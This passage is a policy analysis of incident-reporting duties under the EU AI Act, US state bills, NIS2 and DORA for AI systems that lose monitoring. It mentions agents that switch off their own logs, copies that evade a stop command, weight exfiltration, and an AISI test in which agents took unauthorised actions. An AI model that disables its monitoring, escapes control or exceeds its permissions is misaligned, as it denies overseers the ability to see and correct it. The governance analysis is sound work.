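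Article 73 will require the provider, which is the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
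- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, counts any function of an AI system that does not perform as intended as a malfunction, and gives temporary downtime as an example. High-risk systems must be able to keep logs automatically, so a logging outage fits this description. A separate monitor bought from another company may not be part of the system, in which case its outage may not count. The draft is not binding, and the final version may differ.

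A malfunction is reportable only if it leads to a listed harm. Under the Commission's test, it does so if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without the malfunction. Suppose the screening agent began rejecting every applicant over 50 at 14:20 and rejected thousands of people before the monitor came back. If the monitor would have stopped this within minutes, the outage is a cause of most of the rejections, and the provider would probably have to report the event. If there is no known harm, neither version of the outage is reportable.

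A safeguard failure also differs from the Commission's examples of indirect causes. In each example, the AI system produces something wrong, such as a mistaken reading of a medical scan, and a person or organisation then relies on it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft for assuming that one system and one occurrence cause each incident. That assumption fits monitoring failures poorly, because an outage causes harm only in combination with something else.

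Under the Commission's reading, a missing log does not by itself count as one of the listed harms, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, even though the Act's logging duties belong to a law with that aim. The Commission limits this category to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Lost records do matter for critical infrastructure, where the draft lists the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore, such as patient data or financial transactions, among the signs that a disruption is irreversible. But there must first be a serious disruption, and an agent's activity log is probably not an essential record in this sense.

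The provider has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or affects people across several member states. It may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider and the authority immediately, which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours.

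After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. A provider that plans to disable monitoring must therefore notify an authority first, but only because harm has already occurred.

### EU duties that do not wait for harm

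Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. None of these articles requires anyone to report that logging has stopped. If a full disk stops logging for two hours, the company has no logs from that period to keep, and it is debatable whether it has broken the rule on keeping logs.

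A logging failure can still trigger other duties. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the provider's update stops logging for every customer, the system no longer meets Article 12's requirements, and the provider must act even if no one has been harmed. By contrast, a log that stops because one customer's disk is full does not show that the product is defective.

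The reporting duties most likely to bring a loss of monitoring to an authority's attention are those for a system that "presents a risk". The term comes from EU product law, where it means the potential to harm people's health, safety or other protected interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. Article 79 of the AI Act applies it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware of such a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. Article 26(5) sets an even lower evidence threshold for deployers. A deployer that has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may result in such a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

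These duties can apply before anyone has been harmed, and "reason to consider" and "may" are weak conditions. Whether an outage meets them depends on how much the monitoring was needed to keep the risk acceptable. If a recruiter reviews every rejection before it goes out, two hours without a monitor change little. If the agent rejects a thousand applicants an hour and no person reviews the rejections, the monitor may be the main protection against discrimination, and the system could well present an unacceptable risk without it.

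However, Article 26(5) covers risks from using the system *according to its instructions*. If the instructions require a working log and monitor, a company that runs the agent without them is not following the instructions, so it may have no duty to inform the authority. It would instead be breaching its duty to take measures to follow the instructions, and it could end that breach by repairing the log or stopping the agent. A court might well reject such a literal reading, since it would leave the less careful company with less to report. The Commission's draft doesn't settle the question, because it discusses Article 26(5) only in connection with serious incidents.

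The case for reporting is much stronger under both articles when an agent switches off its own log, because the fault is in the product, other customers may have the same fault, and the deployer has a specific reason to distrust what the agent does next. The risk must still concern health, safety or fundamental rights, so an agent that hides only the deployer's orders for office supplies would not meet that condition.

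### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. If their models pose a "systemic risk", Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, not models, so the Commission refers developers to its guidelines and to Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies may sign the code to help show that they comply.

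According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch outside sources such as media reports and give downstream developers and users a way to report incidents. These requirements could help in the case of the invoice agent, whose developer might otherwise never hear that the agent had switched off a customer's log.

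The outcomes that must be reported under the Code largely follow the AI Act's list of harms. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, which must be reported within five days. Losing monitoring because a disk is full fits none of these categories. A model that disables its developer's monitoring might be involved in a serious breach if it had to break into a protected system to do so, but probably not if it used a permission it already had. Any required report must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, both of which are difficult to provide without logs.

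### Rules for particular sectors

A bank or power company may have to report a monitoring outage under other laws even when the AI laws don't require it. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, defines an incident partly as an event that compromises the availability of stored data, and an empty log fits that definition well. Companies must report only significant incidents, such as those "capable of causing severe operational disruption", and must give an early warning within 24 hours. The EU's directive on critical entities also covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks and other financial firms to report major IT incidents and lets them report significant cyber threats voluntarily. Losing an invoice agent's log for two hours would seldom meet these thresholds, but losing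 the log of an agent that approves a bank's customer payments for the same time might, especially if the bank had to stop the service. Under the Commission's draft, companies that already report under these laws would use Article 73 only for infringements of fundamental rights.

### Results for the two outages

The table assumes that the company is one the law covers and that nobody knows of any harm.

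| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Full disk | Agent switches off its own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Listed harm, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | No report | Possible for a developer's own agent, unlikely for a customer's |
| New York RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Same as California | No report | Same as California |
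| Illinois SB 315, enacted | Same as California | No report | Same as California |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, since replaced | Critical failure of controls, or unrequested behaviour, that shows increased risk of critical harm | Possible for the most capable systems | Possible for the most capable systems |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, pending | Behaviour indicating an attempt to evade oversight | No report | Report within 7 days, once the developer knows |
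| FRONTIER Act, pending | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm or deception | No report | Possible, depending on how "loss of control" is read |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 | Malfunction that leads to a listed harm | No report | No report |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 26(5), from December 2027 | Unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Depends on how much the monitor protected people | Probable if the system can affect those interests |
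| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Code of Practice, in force | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | No report | Only if it involves a serious breach |
| NIS2, critical entities directive and DORA, in force | Significant or major incident | Only if important services suffer or could suffer | Only if important services suffer or could suffer |

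## Whether regulators should be told when no harm is known

Almost none of these laws would require a company to report that a full disk had stopped its monitoring. Legislators may have overlooked such outages, or may have been right to leave them out. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists as contested whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. It also notes that it is difficult to give companies a reason to disclose incidents at all.

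Like the grid operators' reports, a report about the invoice agent would arrive too late to serve as an alarm. It is worth having only if the authority can use it elsewhere, for example to warn other operators or to find out how often monitoring fails.

### Acting before anyone has confirmed harm

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for acting on AI incidents, some of which apply before anyone has confirmed harm. Escalation in the paper means bringing in other countries, which is a much bigger step than telling one regulator. Users work through eight criteria in order, then escalate the incident, send an alert or discard it. The right-hand column applies the criteria to the invoice company's outage.

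| Criterion | Outage with no known harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | No if a disk filled up; unclear until someone finds the cause |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Yes, because the framework has no excluded fields |
| 3. Has AI given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have a dangerous model's weights leaked, or does the developer lack confirmed ability to stop or correct the system? | No |
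| 4. Is the incident part of a pattern? | Only if a recent incident had the same root cause |
| 5. Is the harm severe? | No known harm |
| 6. Does the spread of the incident require international coordination? | No |
| 7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | None known |
| 8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a poorly controlled risk? | Possibly, if other operators could have the same failure |

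An outage from a full disk is discarded at the first criterion because no AI system caused it. An unexplained outage stays in the process while someone looks for the cause, and could normally lead to an alert at most.

In their stress test, Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the details of each. Five led to escalation, including a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and a wave of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. Two led to alerts and three to discards. None of the ten was a loss of monitoring. In the closest case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. This case led to a discard because AI could have helped detect the danger but had not caused it. By the same reasoning, a monitor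 that fails to detect something is not a cause either.

The third criterion is the most likely to cover a loss of monitoring. It calls for immediate escalation, with or without confirmed harm, if a developer lacks *confirmed* ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down. The invoice company can switch its agent off at 14:30 and check with the bank that payments have stopped, so it still has control. With a more capable agent, losing monitoring can make it impossible to confirm control. Suppose a developer sends a stop command to an agent that can start copies of itself on other machines, and the logs of those machines are empty. The developer can't confirm that every copy has stopped, so the criterion, read literally, applies.

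One test result suggests a narrower reading. A coding agent had researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who rejected its contribution, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Probably nobody could have confirmed control over that agent, but the case led only to an alert.

A loss of monitoring alone usually meets two of the three conditions that Gomez and colleagues set for escalating before confirmed harm. Time is short, because the invoice agent sends a payment every three minutes. No single party can see the whole path to harm, because the company can no longer monitor its agent and a supplier would notice only the missing money. The third condition is that severe and irreversible harm is highly probable, and a full disk does not make it so.

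The probability condition therefore decides whether an outage qualifies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's short account of the same work, explains the immediate triggers only by the lack of time and the divided visibility. If those two reasons were enough, most monitoring outages affecting a fast-acting agent would qualify. Still, a short notice to a national regulator could reasonably require fewer than all three conditions.

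Another part of the framework gives more support for early notice. When an incident's consequences are uncertain and may be irreversible, Gomez and colleagues assume the worst case that the first reports allow, because a government that downgrades an incident too early may permanently lose options. At 14:30, the worst case for the invoice company's payments is losing 50,000 euros on the ten it has already sent, which no government needs to know about. If an agent that can reach its own model's weights runs unobserved for half an hour, the worst case is that it has made a copy that nobody can get back. This reasoning supports reporting outages in a few very capable systems rather than outages in general.

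Gomez and colleagues chose the eight criteria from a list of 27 candidates. The candidate closest to a loss of monitoring was detection latency, or how long an incident goes unnoticed. They excluded it because it is a property of the monitoring rather than the incident. Excluding it makes sense for grading an incident that has already been detected. But their process begins with detection, so it can't cover a period in which nobody can detect anything.

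### Reports of safety and security failures

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to focus on the information most likely to change how governments or the public understand the risks. They suggest reporting unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and events that demonstrate a failure of safety or security. A monitor is a safeguard, so its failure fits the last category even if the model did nothing wrong.

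However, the same test excludes most outages. A regulator would learn a great deal from a report that a frontier developer had been unable to monitor its internal agents for a week, but almost nothing from the five-hundredth report of a full disk. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less important to report once people understand them, so they want agencies to have narrow powers to revise what companies must report.

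They also link the breadth of the duty to the work that reporting takes. The law can require simple reports for many kinds of event and reserve demanding ones for narrow categories. When reporting quickly would interfere with repairs, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later, or only if officials ask for them. For an outage, software could write that notice from the records already kept at the first level of the invoice company's ladder.

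Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting on different grounds. For most types of incident they examined, nearly all the early signs of danger are visible only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. This applies to a loss of monitoring too, since the operator may be the only one who knows it happened. But the operator does not know what its system did while it was unmonitored, so it has much less to tell an authority than a developer that has watched its model misbehave.

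That difference weakens a common comparison with near misses. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece from October 2026, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The agents took unauthorised actions in the outside world in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Investigators found no resulting harm. The institute still published an account in August, which other evaluators could use to check their own tests for the same weaknesses.

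This is a good example of a harmless event that was worth reporting. But the institute could describe 19 separate actions because it had evidence of what its agents did. The invoice company's report would contain only two timestamps, a cause and an estimate of 1,200 actions. An authority would learn very little from one such report, except in the rare case where the cause itself is alarming. To learn more, it would have to compare many of them.

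### Voluntary channels

The leading AI companies would prefer to keep precursors and near misses out of mandatory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, took this position in an issue brief on 12 May 2026. It accepts that these events may matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels are generally better for finding and analysing them.

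One argument against requiring reports when no harm is known is that voluntary sharing depends on trust. An engineer at one company may tell a competitor about a strange fault if doing so has no consequences. If the fault might be a reportable event, the company's lawyers will want to review it first, and the competitor may never hear about it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that broad definitions of a reportable event would produce so many reports that officials would struggle to find the serious ones.

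The mechanism is plausible, but the Frontier Model Forum gives no figures for either effect, and its members would have to comply with any such duty. Its evidence that the voluntary route works is also thin. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements, but not how many or what they were. At that point, members shared information only with each other, and the Forum was still exploring sharing with governments. If OpenAI had disclosed a monitoring outage through this channel, the disclosure would have reached its competitors but no regulator.

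Voluntary systems can discourage openness too. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. A mandatory rule puts both in the same position, provided that the companies that would have said nothing comply.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at Governor Newsom's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agree with part of the industry's case. They find that reporting systems work well for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, and that protection from penalties can encourage reports. One of their examples is aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. But they recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, so the need for trust doesn't rule out a duty to report.

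A reporting rule can also be precise without requiring harm. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions tied to either concrete thresholds or categories of harm. A threshold of 1,000 unobserved actions requires no harm, and companies could apply it more consistently than California's "materially increased catastrophic risk". The objection to reporting without known harm is therefore strong against a duty to report every outage, but much weaker against a narrow duty for a few systems. The Forum also asks for voluntary sharing to be kept separate from mandatory reporting, and a law could state that sharing an event voluntarily never creates a duty to report it.

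### How many reports there would be

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a law covered 5,000 systems that run around the clock, and each lost its monitoring once every 500 hours. Each system would have about 17.5 outages a year, so the authority would receive about 87,600 reports. If each took half an hour to handle, the reports would occupy about 26 people full time.

A large regulator could afford 26 people, but they would spend nearly all their time reviewing outages caused by things like full disks and expired passwords. If 1% of outages involved misconduct, that would be 876 of the 87,600 reports, and the staff would have no obvious way to tell which ones.

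A filter that passed 2% of outages would leave about 1,750 reports, and four people could spend four hours on each. The filter's value would depend on which reports it passed. If it passed half of the outages that involved misconduct, one report in four would concern misconduct, instead of one in a hundred. The other half, about 438 cases, would go unreported.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria elsewhere have sometimes produced so many unimportant reports that the important ones were hard to find. They recommend starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and widening it later if the reports justify it. Requiring reports of outages with no known harm would reverse that order. They also cite an estimate that running a mandatory cyber incident reporting system in the US and reviewing the reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think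 the benefits probably exceed this. That estimate is a poor guide to what outage notices would cost, because cyber incident reports take much longer to assess than a notice with two times and a cause.

Regulators may be as likely to receive too few reports as too many. Bommasani and colleagues mention evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If compliance is also low for AI systems, 87,600 is closer to an upper limit, and most reports would come from careful companies.

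The main problem may be that the reports are of little use, rather than that there are too many. NRC staff proposed abolishing a category of nuclear reports that produced 42 or more a year. One person could easily read that many, but the agency had little use for them.

### What an authority could do with the reports

An authority can notice a failure that many companies share. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 systems send their records to the same logging vendor, and a faulty update stops all 400 logs on one day. The 5,000 systems would normally have about 19 outages a day, so the authority would see about twenty times the usual number, even though each company would see only one unremarkable outage. But the vendor's support desk would probably know within hours, so the law could give the authority the same warning by requiring one report from the vendor instead of 400 from its customers.

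Reports could also supply missing statistics. Nobody knows how often monitoring outages in AI agents accompany misconduct, but a regulator with several years of data on the number and causes of outages could at least estimate how often monitoring fails and how often the cause stays unknown. The reports would not need to be prompt for this purpose, and one report could cover many outages.

Few countries seem ready for either task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports go to an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little benefit. This is a reason to set up an office that can act on reports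 before requiring many of them.

### Rewarding companies that monitor less

A company can report a loss of monitoring only if it monitors. The invoice company would file about 18 reports a year because its heartbeat alarm detects every outage. A competitor that has no heartbeat alarm and logs one action in a thousand might file none. An official who compared the two would probably inspect the invoice company, even though its monitoring is better, and its managers might begin to question whether the alarm is worth paying for.

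Arnold and Llerena see this problem with risk assessments and propose a minimum requirement to solve it. For monitoring, the law could require a log of every payment and an alarm when that log stops. Without such a requirement, a reporting duty could leave systems less closely watched than before.

The minimum requirement has to cover detecting outages as well as recording them. If the deadline for a report starts when a company recognises an outage, a company that never checks never has to report. Requiring a heartbeat, a regular signal that monitoring is working, would remove most of the advantage of not checking and cost almost nothing. The low cost also helps answer an objection that Eurasia Review anticipates, that only the largest laboratories could afford demanding standards for logs and reports. The law could also exempt very small companies from part of the duty, as American workplace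 safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records.

Penalties also give companies a reason not to report. A legislature could bar the use of a company's report as evidence against it while leaving the company liable for its conduct. If the invoice agent paid a forged invoice during the outage, the supplier could still sue, but couldn't use the company's own notice as evidence. The AI Incident Reporting Act before Congress contains a protection of this kind for developers.

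### Privacy and openly released models

Some operators keep few records on purpose. A clinic might use an AI system to write up consultations and delete each recording and transcript the same day, because patients speak more freely when these aren't kept. If the law treated every missing record as a loss of monitoring, this policy would put the clinic permanently in breach, even though it protects patients.

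The objection applies more to the minimum level of monitoring than to the report. A notice about an outage can give times, counts and a cause without naming any patient. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information they want companies to disclose would not compromise anyone's privacy, though they acknowledge that detailed usage data might. For the clinic, the law could require a count of the notes written and a heartbeat signal from the program that checks them, but not the notes' contents. The drawback is that investigators would later know that the system wrote 40 notes during an outage but not what was in them.

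Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. The developer then has no loss of monitoring to report, so the duty to report has to fall on whoever runs the system. That departs from the American state laws, which regulate developers.

Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models may be poorly placed to track their models' impact, and suggest relying on the companies that host models for download or run them for customers. They have in mind periodic figures on how widely people use a model, but a company that runs open models for hundreds of customers could also count the outages in its own logging. Such a system would not cover people who run downloaded models at home. Covering them would require monitoring private computers, which is a far greater intrusion than outage reports could justify.

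### Telling others where an operator is blind

Anyone who reads a report sent during an outage learns that nobody is watching the agent. If the invoice company notified an authority at 14:30 and the message leaked, a thief would have until 16:00 to submit forged invoices. Reports sent after the outage are less dangerous, but a series of them may reveal a pattern, such as a disk that fills up at the end of every month. A thief could exploit that pattern, much as American cities exploited the schedule of their air monitors.

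Eurasia Review suggests sending technical details to regulators or affected operators in confidence and publishing a summary that omits the exact weaknesses of defences still in use. Bommasani and colleagues consider it low-risk to disclose commercially sensitive information to a government that protects it well. Such protection would be hard to provide, because attackers would have good reason to steal an archive of outage reports from 5,000 systems.

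Arnold and Llerena also want confidentiality, but they want governments to pass the information to other agencies, allied countries and sometimes vulnerable companies. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The authority could share the causes of outages widely but keep operators' names and outage times to itself, since a company that uses the same faulty logging program only needs to know about the fault.

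The invoice agent handles the company's e-mail, so if an employee notified the authority from that account, the agent could read the notice and learn that nobody was recording its actions. The notice should therefore go through a channel the agent can't read.

### Designs between no reports and a report for every outage

Under one design, the law requires companies to escalate a loss of monitoring internally and keep a record that officials may inspect, but the authority receives no routine reports. For the two-hour outage, the company calls the finance director and records the start, the end, the cause and the checks it made. Inspection can't be the only incentive to comply, because an authority that visited 50 of 5,000 operators a year would reach each one about once a century. It would have to concentrate on companies that had a complaint or an incident. Their outage records would help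 answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena asked about the Hugging Face break-in, such as how long detection took and whether monitoring had identified the problem.

Another design requires companies to report totals periodically. Once a year, the invoice company would report 18 outages, about 10,800 unobserved actions and the number of outages it couldn't explain. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic, aggregated or anonymised reports for many events that need no urgent response. Companies should also report what share of actions they can observe when their monitoring works. The invoice company would report 100% and its competitor 0.1%, so the authority would know that the competitor's lack of outages means little. This works only if at least the authority knows which company submitted each report.

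Another design requires prompt notice only of outages that were caused deliberately, that remain unexplained after a day, or that left a powerful system with no backup monitoring. The invoice company would have to report an agent that switched off its own log, but not its full disk. A frontier developer would have to report an unmonitored agent that could reach its model's weights, even if the cause was a full disk.

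A company that wants to avoid a report can blame the outage on a full disk, so it should have to keep the evidence for its explanation. The exemption for backups creates a more useful incentive, because testing a second monitor may cost a company less than reporting every outage. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reports if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary.

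"Powerful" should refer to what the system can do while unmonitored. Bommasani and colleagues advise matching a rule's thresholds to its purpose. A threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model would miss an agent that controls a bank's payments but is built on a modest model, even though training compute is easy to measure.

| Objection | Internal escalation with open records | Periodic totals | Prompt notice of selected outages |
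|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will share less voluntarily | Good answer: nothing leaves the company routinely | Good answer: no single event stands out | Partial answer: most events stay voluntary |
| Too many reports | Good answer: there are none to read | Good answer: software can add them up | Good answer if the selection works |
| The authority has no use for them | Partial answer: they help after an incident | Good answer: they show how often monitoring fails | Partial answer: they allow warnings to others |
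| Monitoring less becomes attractive | No answer without a legal minimum | Partial answer: the observed share exposes it | No answer without a legal minimum |
| Privacy | Partial answer: inspectors may see personal data | Good answer | Good answer if the notice omits content |
| Reports reveal blind spots | Good answer while records stay inside | Good answer: totals omit the times | Weak answer: it needs a secure channel |

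The designs work better together. Inspectors can check the totals against the internal records, and the totals show whether a company that never sends a prompt notice also claims implausibly few unexplained outages. Internal escalation and annual totals would cost the invoice company very little, since its software already counts what both require. Prompt notice is harder to justify for a company like this than for the few operators whose agents could do irreversible damage.

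An authority could start by requiring totals from all the operators the law covers and prompt notices from those few, then review both requirements after two or three years. If the notices had led to no warning, inspection or rule change by then, the authority would have the same reason to abolish them that the NRC staff had.
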